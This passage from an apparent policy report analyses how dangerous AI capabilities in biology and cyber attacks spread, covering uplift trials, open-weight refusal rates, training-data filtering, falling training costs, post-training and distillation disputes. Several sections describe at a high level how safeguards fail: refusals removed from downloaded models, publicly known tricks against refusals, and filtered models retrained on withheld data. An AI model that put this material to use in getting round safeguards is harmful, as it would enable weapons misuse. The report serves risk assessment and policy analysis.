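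The trial also doesn't show what people trained to use the models could do. Participants had four hours of instruction, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. In other ways, participants had an easier task than a real attacker, who would have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the separate steps into one project.

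### What developers conclude about newer models

Anthropic defines two levels of dangerous chemical and biological weapons capability. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to take a novel weapon from design to use.

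Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in its system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests. It says nobody can be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold, so the classification is a precaution and does not contradict the trial. The company made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5 in July and later about Claude Sonnet 5.5. It concluded that neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 reaches CB-2, but called the decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones.

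The evidence that made it hesitate came from trained users. Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with six experts in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs produced better plans than any specialist pair. Outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters, and no group worked without the model, but the result is far beyond what novices achieved in 2025.

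All of this work was on paper, and Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. In a separate exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic attack with the model's help, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The teams reported that the model helped least with acquisition and production, the stages where the physical barriers are. Anthropic also observed that the model was much less useful to people who lacked scientific expertise or skill with language models. A published model may therefore give a dangerous capability to a few thousand trained biologists while helping everyone else only slightly more than a search engine would.

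This fits the view of Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, who says in the Digi24 report that AI amplifies existing expertise. Anthropic expects Mythos 5 to speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and to materially improve their chances. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on the threshold's wording. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier version concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic describes the stricter wording, about replacing world-leading specialists, as a clarification. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording. In an outside review of the same decision for the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out how much the decision depends on exercises with human participants, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

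### Open models and the questions they answer

Anthropic uses filters to restrict public access to these abilities. In Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, blocked biology questions go to a weaker model, and only vetted researchers get full access. With a downloaded open-weight model, the only obstacle is the model's own refusals, which users can remove.

In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 and found that it answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI asked the questions both directly and with publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. It did not try a copy with the refusals removed, so it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

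SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, also tested ability. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, none of which the model refused, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI used a different set of requests, which may be why it saw some refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates varied by more than 90 percentage points across 52 open and closed models given questions that a model should not answer for the general public.

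If SaferAI is right about the short lag, the knowledge that worries Anthropic at the CB-1 level is probably no longer rare. The harm itself is still rare. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project or carried one out by itself. People have tried to use chatbots for this purpose. In 2025, for example, Indian police investigated an alleged plot whose members had looked up how to produce a toxin, although it is unclear whether the answers helped them. However, a lack of attacks is weak evidence about capability, because few people want to commit one.

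### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Unlike chatbots, which learn mainly from text, biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences. They can propose new sequences much as a chatbot proposes new sentences. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks chatbots currently have a relatively limited effect on biological risk but that specialised models could change this, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting.

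Rules that use training compute as a sign of danger fit these models poorly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because a model a small fraction of the size of a leading chatbot could be dangerous in this field. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

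One can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its parameters by the number of units of data it learned from, and then by six. The largest version of Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

Training Evo 2 took 22 times as many operations as the biological threshold and about a forty-fifth as many as the general one. Sastry and colleagues put the price of 10²⁶ operations in early 2024 at at least $100 million. At that price, the computing would cost a little over $2 million, which a university could afford. Anyone can download Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale was more cautious with ESM3, a 2024 protein model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train, and published the weights of only the smallest version.

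Even the lower threshold would have missed AlphaFold 2, and it also misses cases where someone cheaply trains a published model further on a small, well-chosen set of sequences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that capability in general AI grows predictably with computing and data, whereas in biology a fairly light model can design new viruses after further training on detailed genetic data. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute did this with Evo 1 and Evo 2 and obtained 16 working viruses, all of a kind that infects only bacteria.

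They also had to build and test about 300 candidates to find those 16, even though they were experts with a well-run laboratory. A biological design model produces a sequence without instructions that would tell a beginner how to use it. The spread of these models therefore mainly increases what trained people can attempt, and those people still have to do the same laboratory work. General models may partly supply the missing guidance, because they can explain a procedure, and they can now do some design work too. In a private test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was better than a simple use of ESM-2, a specialised protein model, at predicting which altered proteins would still assemble correctly.

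### Leaving the knowledge out

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by removing documents on the most dangerous parts of biology from its training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed and did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The models still performed poorly on dangerous biology after 300 million tokens of it, and withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

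Filtering held up much better than Llama 2 Chat's safety training, which took $200 to remove. But an attacker with more money and more text could continue training past 300 million tokens. A larger model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology that remains, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information provided in the prompt. A user who can find the right papers, or connect the model to a search engine, gets around much of the protection.

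Filtering has had less success in models of DNA. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on them. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) restored part of the missing ability by training the model further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. These sequences are in public databases, so an attacker with the right skills would not have to collect them in a laboratory.

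Closed developers may be doing something similar. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness on biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. But closed developers need this protection least, since they control access to their models. For open-weight models, filtering keeps the capability rare only if every developer near the frontier does it, because an attacker will download whichever model contains the most biological knowledge. Filtering also does not remove that knowledge from weights already in circulation.

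## Expense: what it costs to train a model to a given level

An actor who can afford to train a model from scratch avoids the refusals, filtered training data and restricted release that limit the use of models trained by others. Few organisations could pay the price that Sastry and colleagues gave for 10²⁶ operations. But the price of reaching a given level of capability falls much faster than the price of a given amount of computing.

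### Two causes of falling cost

Chips perform more operations per dollar each year. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that operations per dollar doubled about every two years for the GPUs used in machine learning, or about 1.4-fold a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a rate of about 1.3-fold a year.

The other cause is rising algorithmic efficiency, which researchers usually take to include better training data. The two causes multiply: if chips halve the price of an operation and methods halve the number of operations, the cost falls to a quarter. With h for the yearly improvement in hardware and a for the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency,

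cost after t years = initial cost / (h × a)^t

and the time until the cost falls to some target is

t = ln(initial cost / target cost) / ln(h × a)

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today and that h is 1.37, between the two rates above. The wait until it costs $1 million then depends on a:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (a) | Cost after one year | Time until it costs $1 million |
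|---|---|---|
| None | $73 million | 14.6 years |
| 3-fold | $24 million | 3.3 years |
| 6-fold | $12 million | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | $4.6 million | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | $1.2 million | 1.0 year |

The wait depends on the logarithm of a, so a 20-fold disagreement about a changes the wait by only a factor of about three. The cost on a given date is far more sensitive to a. After two years, the same capability would cost $5.9 million at the 3-fold rate and about $15,000 at the 60-fold rate.

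The formula covers only the computing for the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments, and it assumes that both rates stay constant. Still, recorded prices have fallen at roughly the pace of its slower rows. Pilz and colleagues report that training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. These falls work out at about 3.8-fold and 3.2-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware.

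### Estimates from past models

Measuring algorithmic efficiency properly requires training old and new designs at many sizes and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. This is too expensive at the scale of leading models, so most researchers instead use statistical analysis of results from models that companies happened to release.

The 3-fold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Its central estimate is that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. Ho's team also compared the pace of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, and only 2017 stood out clearly. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's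 language models, that year.

This kind of estimate is very uncertain. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, and Ho concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that progress might be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected for, an objection Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

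Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can also change about tenfold depending on the performance threshold chosen. Early models reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so better methods appear to have contributed little, whereas better methods appear to explain almost all of the improvement when the threshold is hard.

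Benchmarks pose a related problem, because models master most of them within a year or two, too soon to show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining results from 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale of capability. They then wrote a model's capability C as

C = k log F + b

Here F is training compute, k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the members of each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297,

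exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so compute requirements fell about 6-fold a year. Since k sits in the denominator of an exponent, a moderate error in it becomes a large error in the result. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4-fold and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and the intervals for the three families together stretch from 1, meaning no gain at all, to 50. Each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues also had to assume, for lack of data, that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs.

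The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he tracked the smallest training run that had reached it so far. The median rate at which the size of that run fell was 16-fold a year. A mean that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold.

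MIRI measured how fast followers catch up with leaders, which is a different quantity from the one in the 2024 study. Its estimate covered 2023 to 2025 and included both gains from post-training and models trained on the outputs of better ones. This catch-up rate is more relevant to diffusion, since followers can use whatever the leaders have made available. It does not measure how fast the leaders themselves would improve with a fixed amount of compute.

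MIRI's figures also depend heavily on individual models. The rate is about 2-fold a year at one score and about 30,000-fold at another. The second figure is so high partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that score with an enormous training run about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with far less compute. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that Grok 3 and one LLaMA model explained most of the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the mean fell to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the point.

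Other objections held up. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and recent models often use more inference compute per answer, so a falling training cost may overstate how much cheaper the ability has become. The author and the critic then forecast how small a training run could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its September 2025 release. The author predicted a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold. They nearly agreed on the reduction as measured by the index, but disagreed about how much of it to count as real progress.

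Epoch AI surveyed these and other estimates, and its best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's researcher estimates 20-fold, with an interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. If the true rate is between 3-fold and 20-fold, a range that covers most of the central estimates, the capability in the example would cost $1 million after 1.4 to 3.3 years.

### Gains that depend on scale

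If training methods became ten times as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the two models' fairly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks much of the discrepancy comes from better data and from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models to test how scale affects the gain from new methods. They define this gain as a function f(C) of the compute C that the old method uses, so the new method matches the old one with C / f(C) operations. If f is the same at every scale, small and large developers save the same fraction of their costs.

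For most of the innovations tested, f looked roughly constant and the gain was below 2-fold. Combining innovations gave a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. The transformer's advantage, however, grew with performance. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one piece at a time, to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

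Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate for a typical notable model of 2023. At that size, moving from the LSTM to the early transformer gives a 352-fold gain. Dividing extra compute better between model size and data gives a further 3.7-fold gain, because developers had been making models too large for the data they used. All other changes together contribute 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

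With only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain from better algorithms over roughly the same period was about 20-fold. Chips improved about 32-fold in ten years, so developers working at that scale gained more from hardware than from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers much more than small ones, and that the usual headline rates apply only to developers who kept increasing their compute.

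This finding offers little reassurance about diffusion, because "small" here means extremely small. At the early 2024 price of $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, 10¹⁶ operations cost about one cent, and even the reference run for 2023 would cost only about $13,000. A group with $1 million could buy 10²⁴ operations, which is beyond the range that Gundlach and colleagues considered, so the finding gives little indication of whether such a group is too small to benefit.

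It matters more for the assumption that *a* stays constant. Where the gain from a method grows with scale, costs have fallen fastest for the abilities that first required the largest training runs, which are also the most likely to be dangerous. But each fall in cost also shrinks the training run, so the next method of this kind will save less. The price of a fixed level of capability could therefore drop quickly at first and more slowly later.

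Past rates of efficiency growth are also a weak guide to the future because they depend on the baseline. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with a constant 2-fold efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer. Across a series of ever larger models of this kind, efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but when compared with the ordinary transformer it doubles once and then stops growing. A developer who already has a modern transformer cannot repeat the gain that came from abandoning the LSTM.

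They extrapolate far beyond their experiments, which ended at about 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. Epoch AI objects that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. Few people have tuned LSTMs at large sizes, so better tuning might narrow the difference. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) supports the central claim about the transformer, putting its gain at 20-fold to 50-fold based on the original translation results. In the study's own small experiments, methods that need scale made performance worse, while methods that work at any size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold.

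Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may be the larger omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of published model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Measured together, the gains came to 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the capability in the example would take about six years to fall to $1 million.

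Patel and Han worked at too small a scale to capture every effect. Some changes to the model stabilise very large runs but save nothing in small runs that were never at risk of failing. Carefully chosen text, by contrast, may help small models most, because large ones can tolerate a good deal of poor text. These collections of text are public, which matters for diffusion because a newcomer can download years of other people's work on data before paying for any training.

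### More actors at the old level, and a higher frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, which spreads old capabilities, and a performance effect, which raises the frontier. They trace both effects through three groups: large investors who advance the frontier, companies that can pay for substantial training runs but stay behind the frontier, and individuals or academics with little compute. A new capability reaches the groups in that order.

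A later summary by Heim and Pilz, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, stresses that this happens even if the leaders never share their models. Restricting access to a closed model can therefore keep a capability rare only until others can afford to train their own.

Pilz and colleagues simplify by assuming that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods and that nobody uses a model trained by someone else. The first assumption has been far from true at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for only about a 1.4-fold increase a year, so spending on each run must have grown about 3-fold a year.

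On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year; GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. They estimate that better methods alone would have raised the frontier by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. Somewhat more than half of the progress therefore seems to come from methods, which followers can often copy, and most of the rest comes from larger training runs, which they have to pay for.

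Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach older capability levels fell, as the access effect predicts. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen models show a faster change. According to MIRI, one released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. That would be a roughly 40-fold reduction a year, though one pair of models from one company cannot establish a rate.

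Bigger spenders do not always have better methods. Sanderson and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips. Llama performed about as well or worse. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures, and GPU hours are a rough measure. But even if DeepSeek used several times as much compute as it reported, its model still matched one trained with much more.

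A follower with the same methods as the leader, but a budget R times smaller, matches the leader's present model after

t = ln R / ln(h × a)

years. With a hundredth of the budget, the wait is the one in the table, between 1.0 and 3.3 years for the four rates of algorithmic progress. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag for GLM-5.3 would, by the same formula, imply a budget between about a quarter and two thirds of the leader's. If Z.ai spent much less than that, then it had better methods than the leaders or found a way to benefit from their work without repeating it.

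Sudden jumps in ability fit the model better. Pilz and colleagues expect that when an advance unlocks a new kind of ability, the largest investors will have it to themselves until costs fall, much as Anthropic did with full browser exploits in the spring of 2026. They also expect followers to narrow the gap wherever performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so larger budgets have barely improved performance on that task since then. If its targets are weak, a dangerous capability may reach its ceiling well below the frontier.

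### Whether limits on compute would slow the research

If better methods make dangerous models cheaper to train, a government might try to slow the search for such methods by limiting researchers' compute. To test how well this would work, Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the experiments used in the paper that introduced each one.

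About half of the innovations could have been developed under very strict limits, whether a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or a cap on hardware at eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no operations to develop, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers only have to check that it runs faster. The transformer experiments used a single machine with eight older GPUs and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly $40 of computing at early 2024 prices.

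Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model, so the research used more compute than he counted. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, and might turn to methods that need less of it.

Limits on compute may matter more in future. The compute used by innovations that needed a significant amount of it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the medians for such innovations in 2028 will be about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress, and they would still be 10 to 100 times below what the leading models of 2025 used.

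Gundlach and colleagues expect a stronger effect, because a developer under a cap cannot get the gains that appear only in large runs. Their measure also differs partly from Barnett's, which counts every innovation equally and asks whether somebody could have invented it, whereas they weigh innovations by how much compute they save. Two innovations account for most of those savings. Inventing one of them, the transformer, took about a hundredth of the computing power that an eight-chip cap would allow, so a cap would not have prevented its invention, but developers under the cap would have missed most of its benefits.

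A cap might also have hidden those benefits. Methods that greatly improve large models can do little for small ones, or even make them worse, as happened in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, so researchers restricted to small runs could discard a valuable method. Strict limits on compute would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress, but researchers could keep finding the smaller savings that work at any size.

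## Expense: capability gained without a large training run

People who use a published model do not have to pay for a large training run, so the falling price of one matters little to them. The developer has already done the pretraining, and users can make the model more capable by training it a little further, training it on a better model's answers, letting it compute for longer on each question, or connecting it to better tools.

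### Further training of a finished model

GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case. In *GLM-5.3*, the description that accompanies the weights, Z.ai states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The two models came only about two months apart. With a limit of two hours per task, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of the 869 exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym, and GLM-5.3 solved 105. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a hard test of command-line work, the score rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. Knowledge improved less. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the score with tools rose from 54.7% to 62.5%. These are Z.ai's own figures, but CAISI and the Japanese institute found a similar jump in exploit writing.

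Z.ai used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This required thousands of attempts at realistic tasks, each in a simulated workspace with a way of judging the result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company's staff could not build enough of these, so AI agents built many. A separate grading agent first checked that a task was solvable. Its verdict counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one.

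Axios reports that Z.ai also had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding security flaws. Its skill at exploiting flaws grew more than the company had intended. A developer can therefore gain a dangerous capability as a by-product of training it was already paying for.

Z.ai's description gives no figure for the compute this took, but figures are available for other models. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, its likely base model. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also computes for longer before it answers. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model, and raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

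One can turn these shares into a rough price. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai trained the base of that earlier model on 27 trillion tokens. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token. A base with that many active parameters and that much text would need about

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations

or $6.5 million of computing at early 2024 prices. Post-training that took between a tenth and a fifth as much would cost $0.65 million to $1.3 million, plus salaries, failed experiments and the work of building the tasks.

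Z.ai may well have spent more. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months, and thinks it could soon make up most of the total. In the most extreme case so far, Grok 4, xAI reportedly used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, or about 10²⁶ operations, according to reports cited by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Ord adds that this does not seem to have improved performance much. Post-training can add some capabilities cheaply, but a developer who uses enough compute for it can spend as much as on a new model.

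Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had the same starting point as Z.ai, but lacked the collection of tasks and graders, engineers who knew how to use them, and a cluster able to train a model of 753 billion parameters. Few people seem to have tried training its successor, GLM-5.3, further. Hugging Face, where most developers publish open-weight models, lists three versions that others have trained further and 37 that they have only compressed. These counts exclude modified copies that are kept private, as an attacker's would be.

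The shortage of expertise may not last. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can post-train another model on its own, and Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 points, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2. A weak base model is harder to overcome, because reasoning training works well only on a model that already has substantial relevant knowledge.

### Learning from a better model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining the student sees a text and learns to predict the word that actually came next. A teacher can supply more than this, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The student then adjusts its weights to minimise

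−Σ p_teacher(w) × log p_student(w)

where the sum runs over all possible next words w. If the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 60% and "physician" 35%, the student learns from one example that both words fit. DistilBERT, an early and much-cited case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the computing, according to Epoch AI. That 3% excludes the cost of training the teacher.

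Outsiders usually cannot see all of a closed model's probabilities, but with only a customer account they can collect its written answers and train another model on them. The answers give the new model less information per word than the full probabilities would. Companies openly train on the outputs of models they own or have permission to use. Meta, for example, trained two of its Llama 4 models partly by distillation from a larger one. A closed developer's terms of service may forbid competitors from doing this with its models.

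In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting answers from Claude. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* cites Anthropic's figures of more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fake accounts. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic linked over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot.

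If the average exchange produced 2,000 tokens, at $25 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would have cost about $800,000 and produced 32 billion tokens, a little over a thousandth of the text used to train the base of GLM-5. Longer exchanges would raise both numbers, but answers in this quantity can hardly replace pretraining. They are more useful for teaching a model that already knows the material how to reason, write code or use tools, so the buyer still needs such a model.

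### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The following week Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, wrote on X that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training. The Treasury Secretary said he was considering sanctions.

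The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded", and China's Ministry of Commerce then rejected them too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the ministry's statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

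The American government does not object to distillation as such. Kratsios described legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that the distinction could let the government act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general. The distinction would be hard to enforce, because one cannot tell from a training set how its owner obtained it.

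The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June, and The Standard reports that the US government had the model withdrawn about a month before Kimi K3 appeared. In that time Moonshot could have gathered answers for post-training, but hardly enough to pretrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. If the allegation about chips in Thailand is also true, it too suggests that Fable's contribution was limited, since a company that could reach the frontier cheaply by copying would have less need for the chips. A State Department cable from April describes distilled models as matching the original on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost without replicating its full performance.

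### Whether blocked topics explain Kimi K3's weak exploits

Kimi K3 did nearly as well as the leading American models on several general tests but far worse at writing exploits. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain the gap. They block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain very little on the subject, and a model trained on it would learn to program without learning to write exploits. This explanation fits the skills that Anthropic said Moonshot had targeted, which DW lists as reasoning, programming, data analysis, tool use, computer vision and operating a computer.

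Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 directly on security tasks, so the model allows a partial test. All scores in the table below come from Z.ai except Claude Opus 4.8's exploit score, which CAISI measured.

| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 81.0% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 85.0% |
| Difficult academic questions, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% | 59.8% | 57.9% |
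| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 38.1% |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are about equally good at command-line work, and both score 60 on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. They differ greatly on exploits. This could be because Kimi K3 learned from filtered answers and GLM-5.3 from practice, or because Moonshot distilled nothing and did less security training.

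Opus 4.8's results suggest that Kimi K3's weakness at exploits needs no special explanation. Anthropic can train its own models without its public filters, yet Opus 4.8 has much the same profile as Kimi K3, with good scores for coding and finding flaws and a poor one for exploits. A model can evidently have strong general ability and still be poor at writing exploits without any distillation. Kimi K3 does trail Opus 4.8 by six points on exploits despite being slightly better at the other three tests, so missing data may account for a little of its weakness. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model on a closed model's answers, leaving the blocked topics out of one copy's data, but only someone able to switch off the closed model's filters could run it.

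Even if the hypothesis is right about Kimi K3, filters gave little lasting protection. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so Z.ai could let its model learn from trial and error without a teacher model. In biology, by contrast, checking whether an altered virus behaves as planned takes a laboratory, so a developer who could not get a better model's answers would find them much harder to replace.

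### Longer computation, better tools and restricted data

Some gains need no further training at all. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call most of these non-model gains, meaning improvements that do not come from a better base model or from standard post-training. They distinguish three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from more computing per question, for example by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers and combine the best parts.
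- Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, detailed instructions, or software that divides a job among several copies. Such software is called a scaffold. Goemans and colleagues also include further training for one narrow purpose.
- Asset gain comes from something that the developer and its testers do not have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised equipment.

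One cited example of inference gain is a version of Alibaba's Qwen with only 4 billion parameters. It performed about as well as OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini once researchers had it generate many lines of reasoning and repeatedly merge them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

In Z.ai's results on ExploitGym, extra computing time helped both models but did not make up for the training Kimi K3 lacked. Raising the time limit per task from two hours to six increased the number of tasks solved from 36 to 70 for Kimi K3 and from 105 to 130 for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 still solved fewer tasks in six hours than GLM-5.3 did in two.

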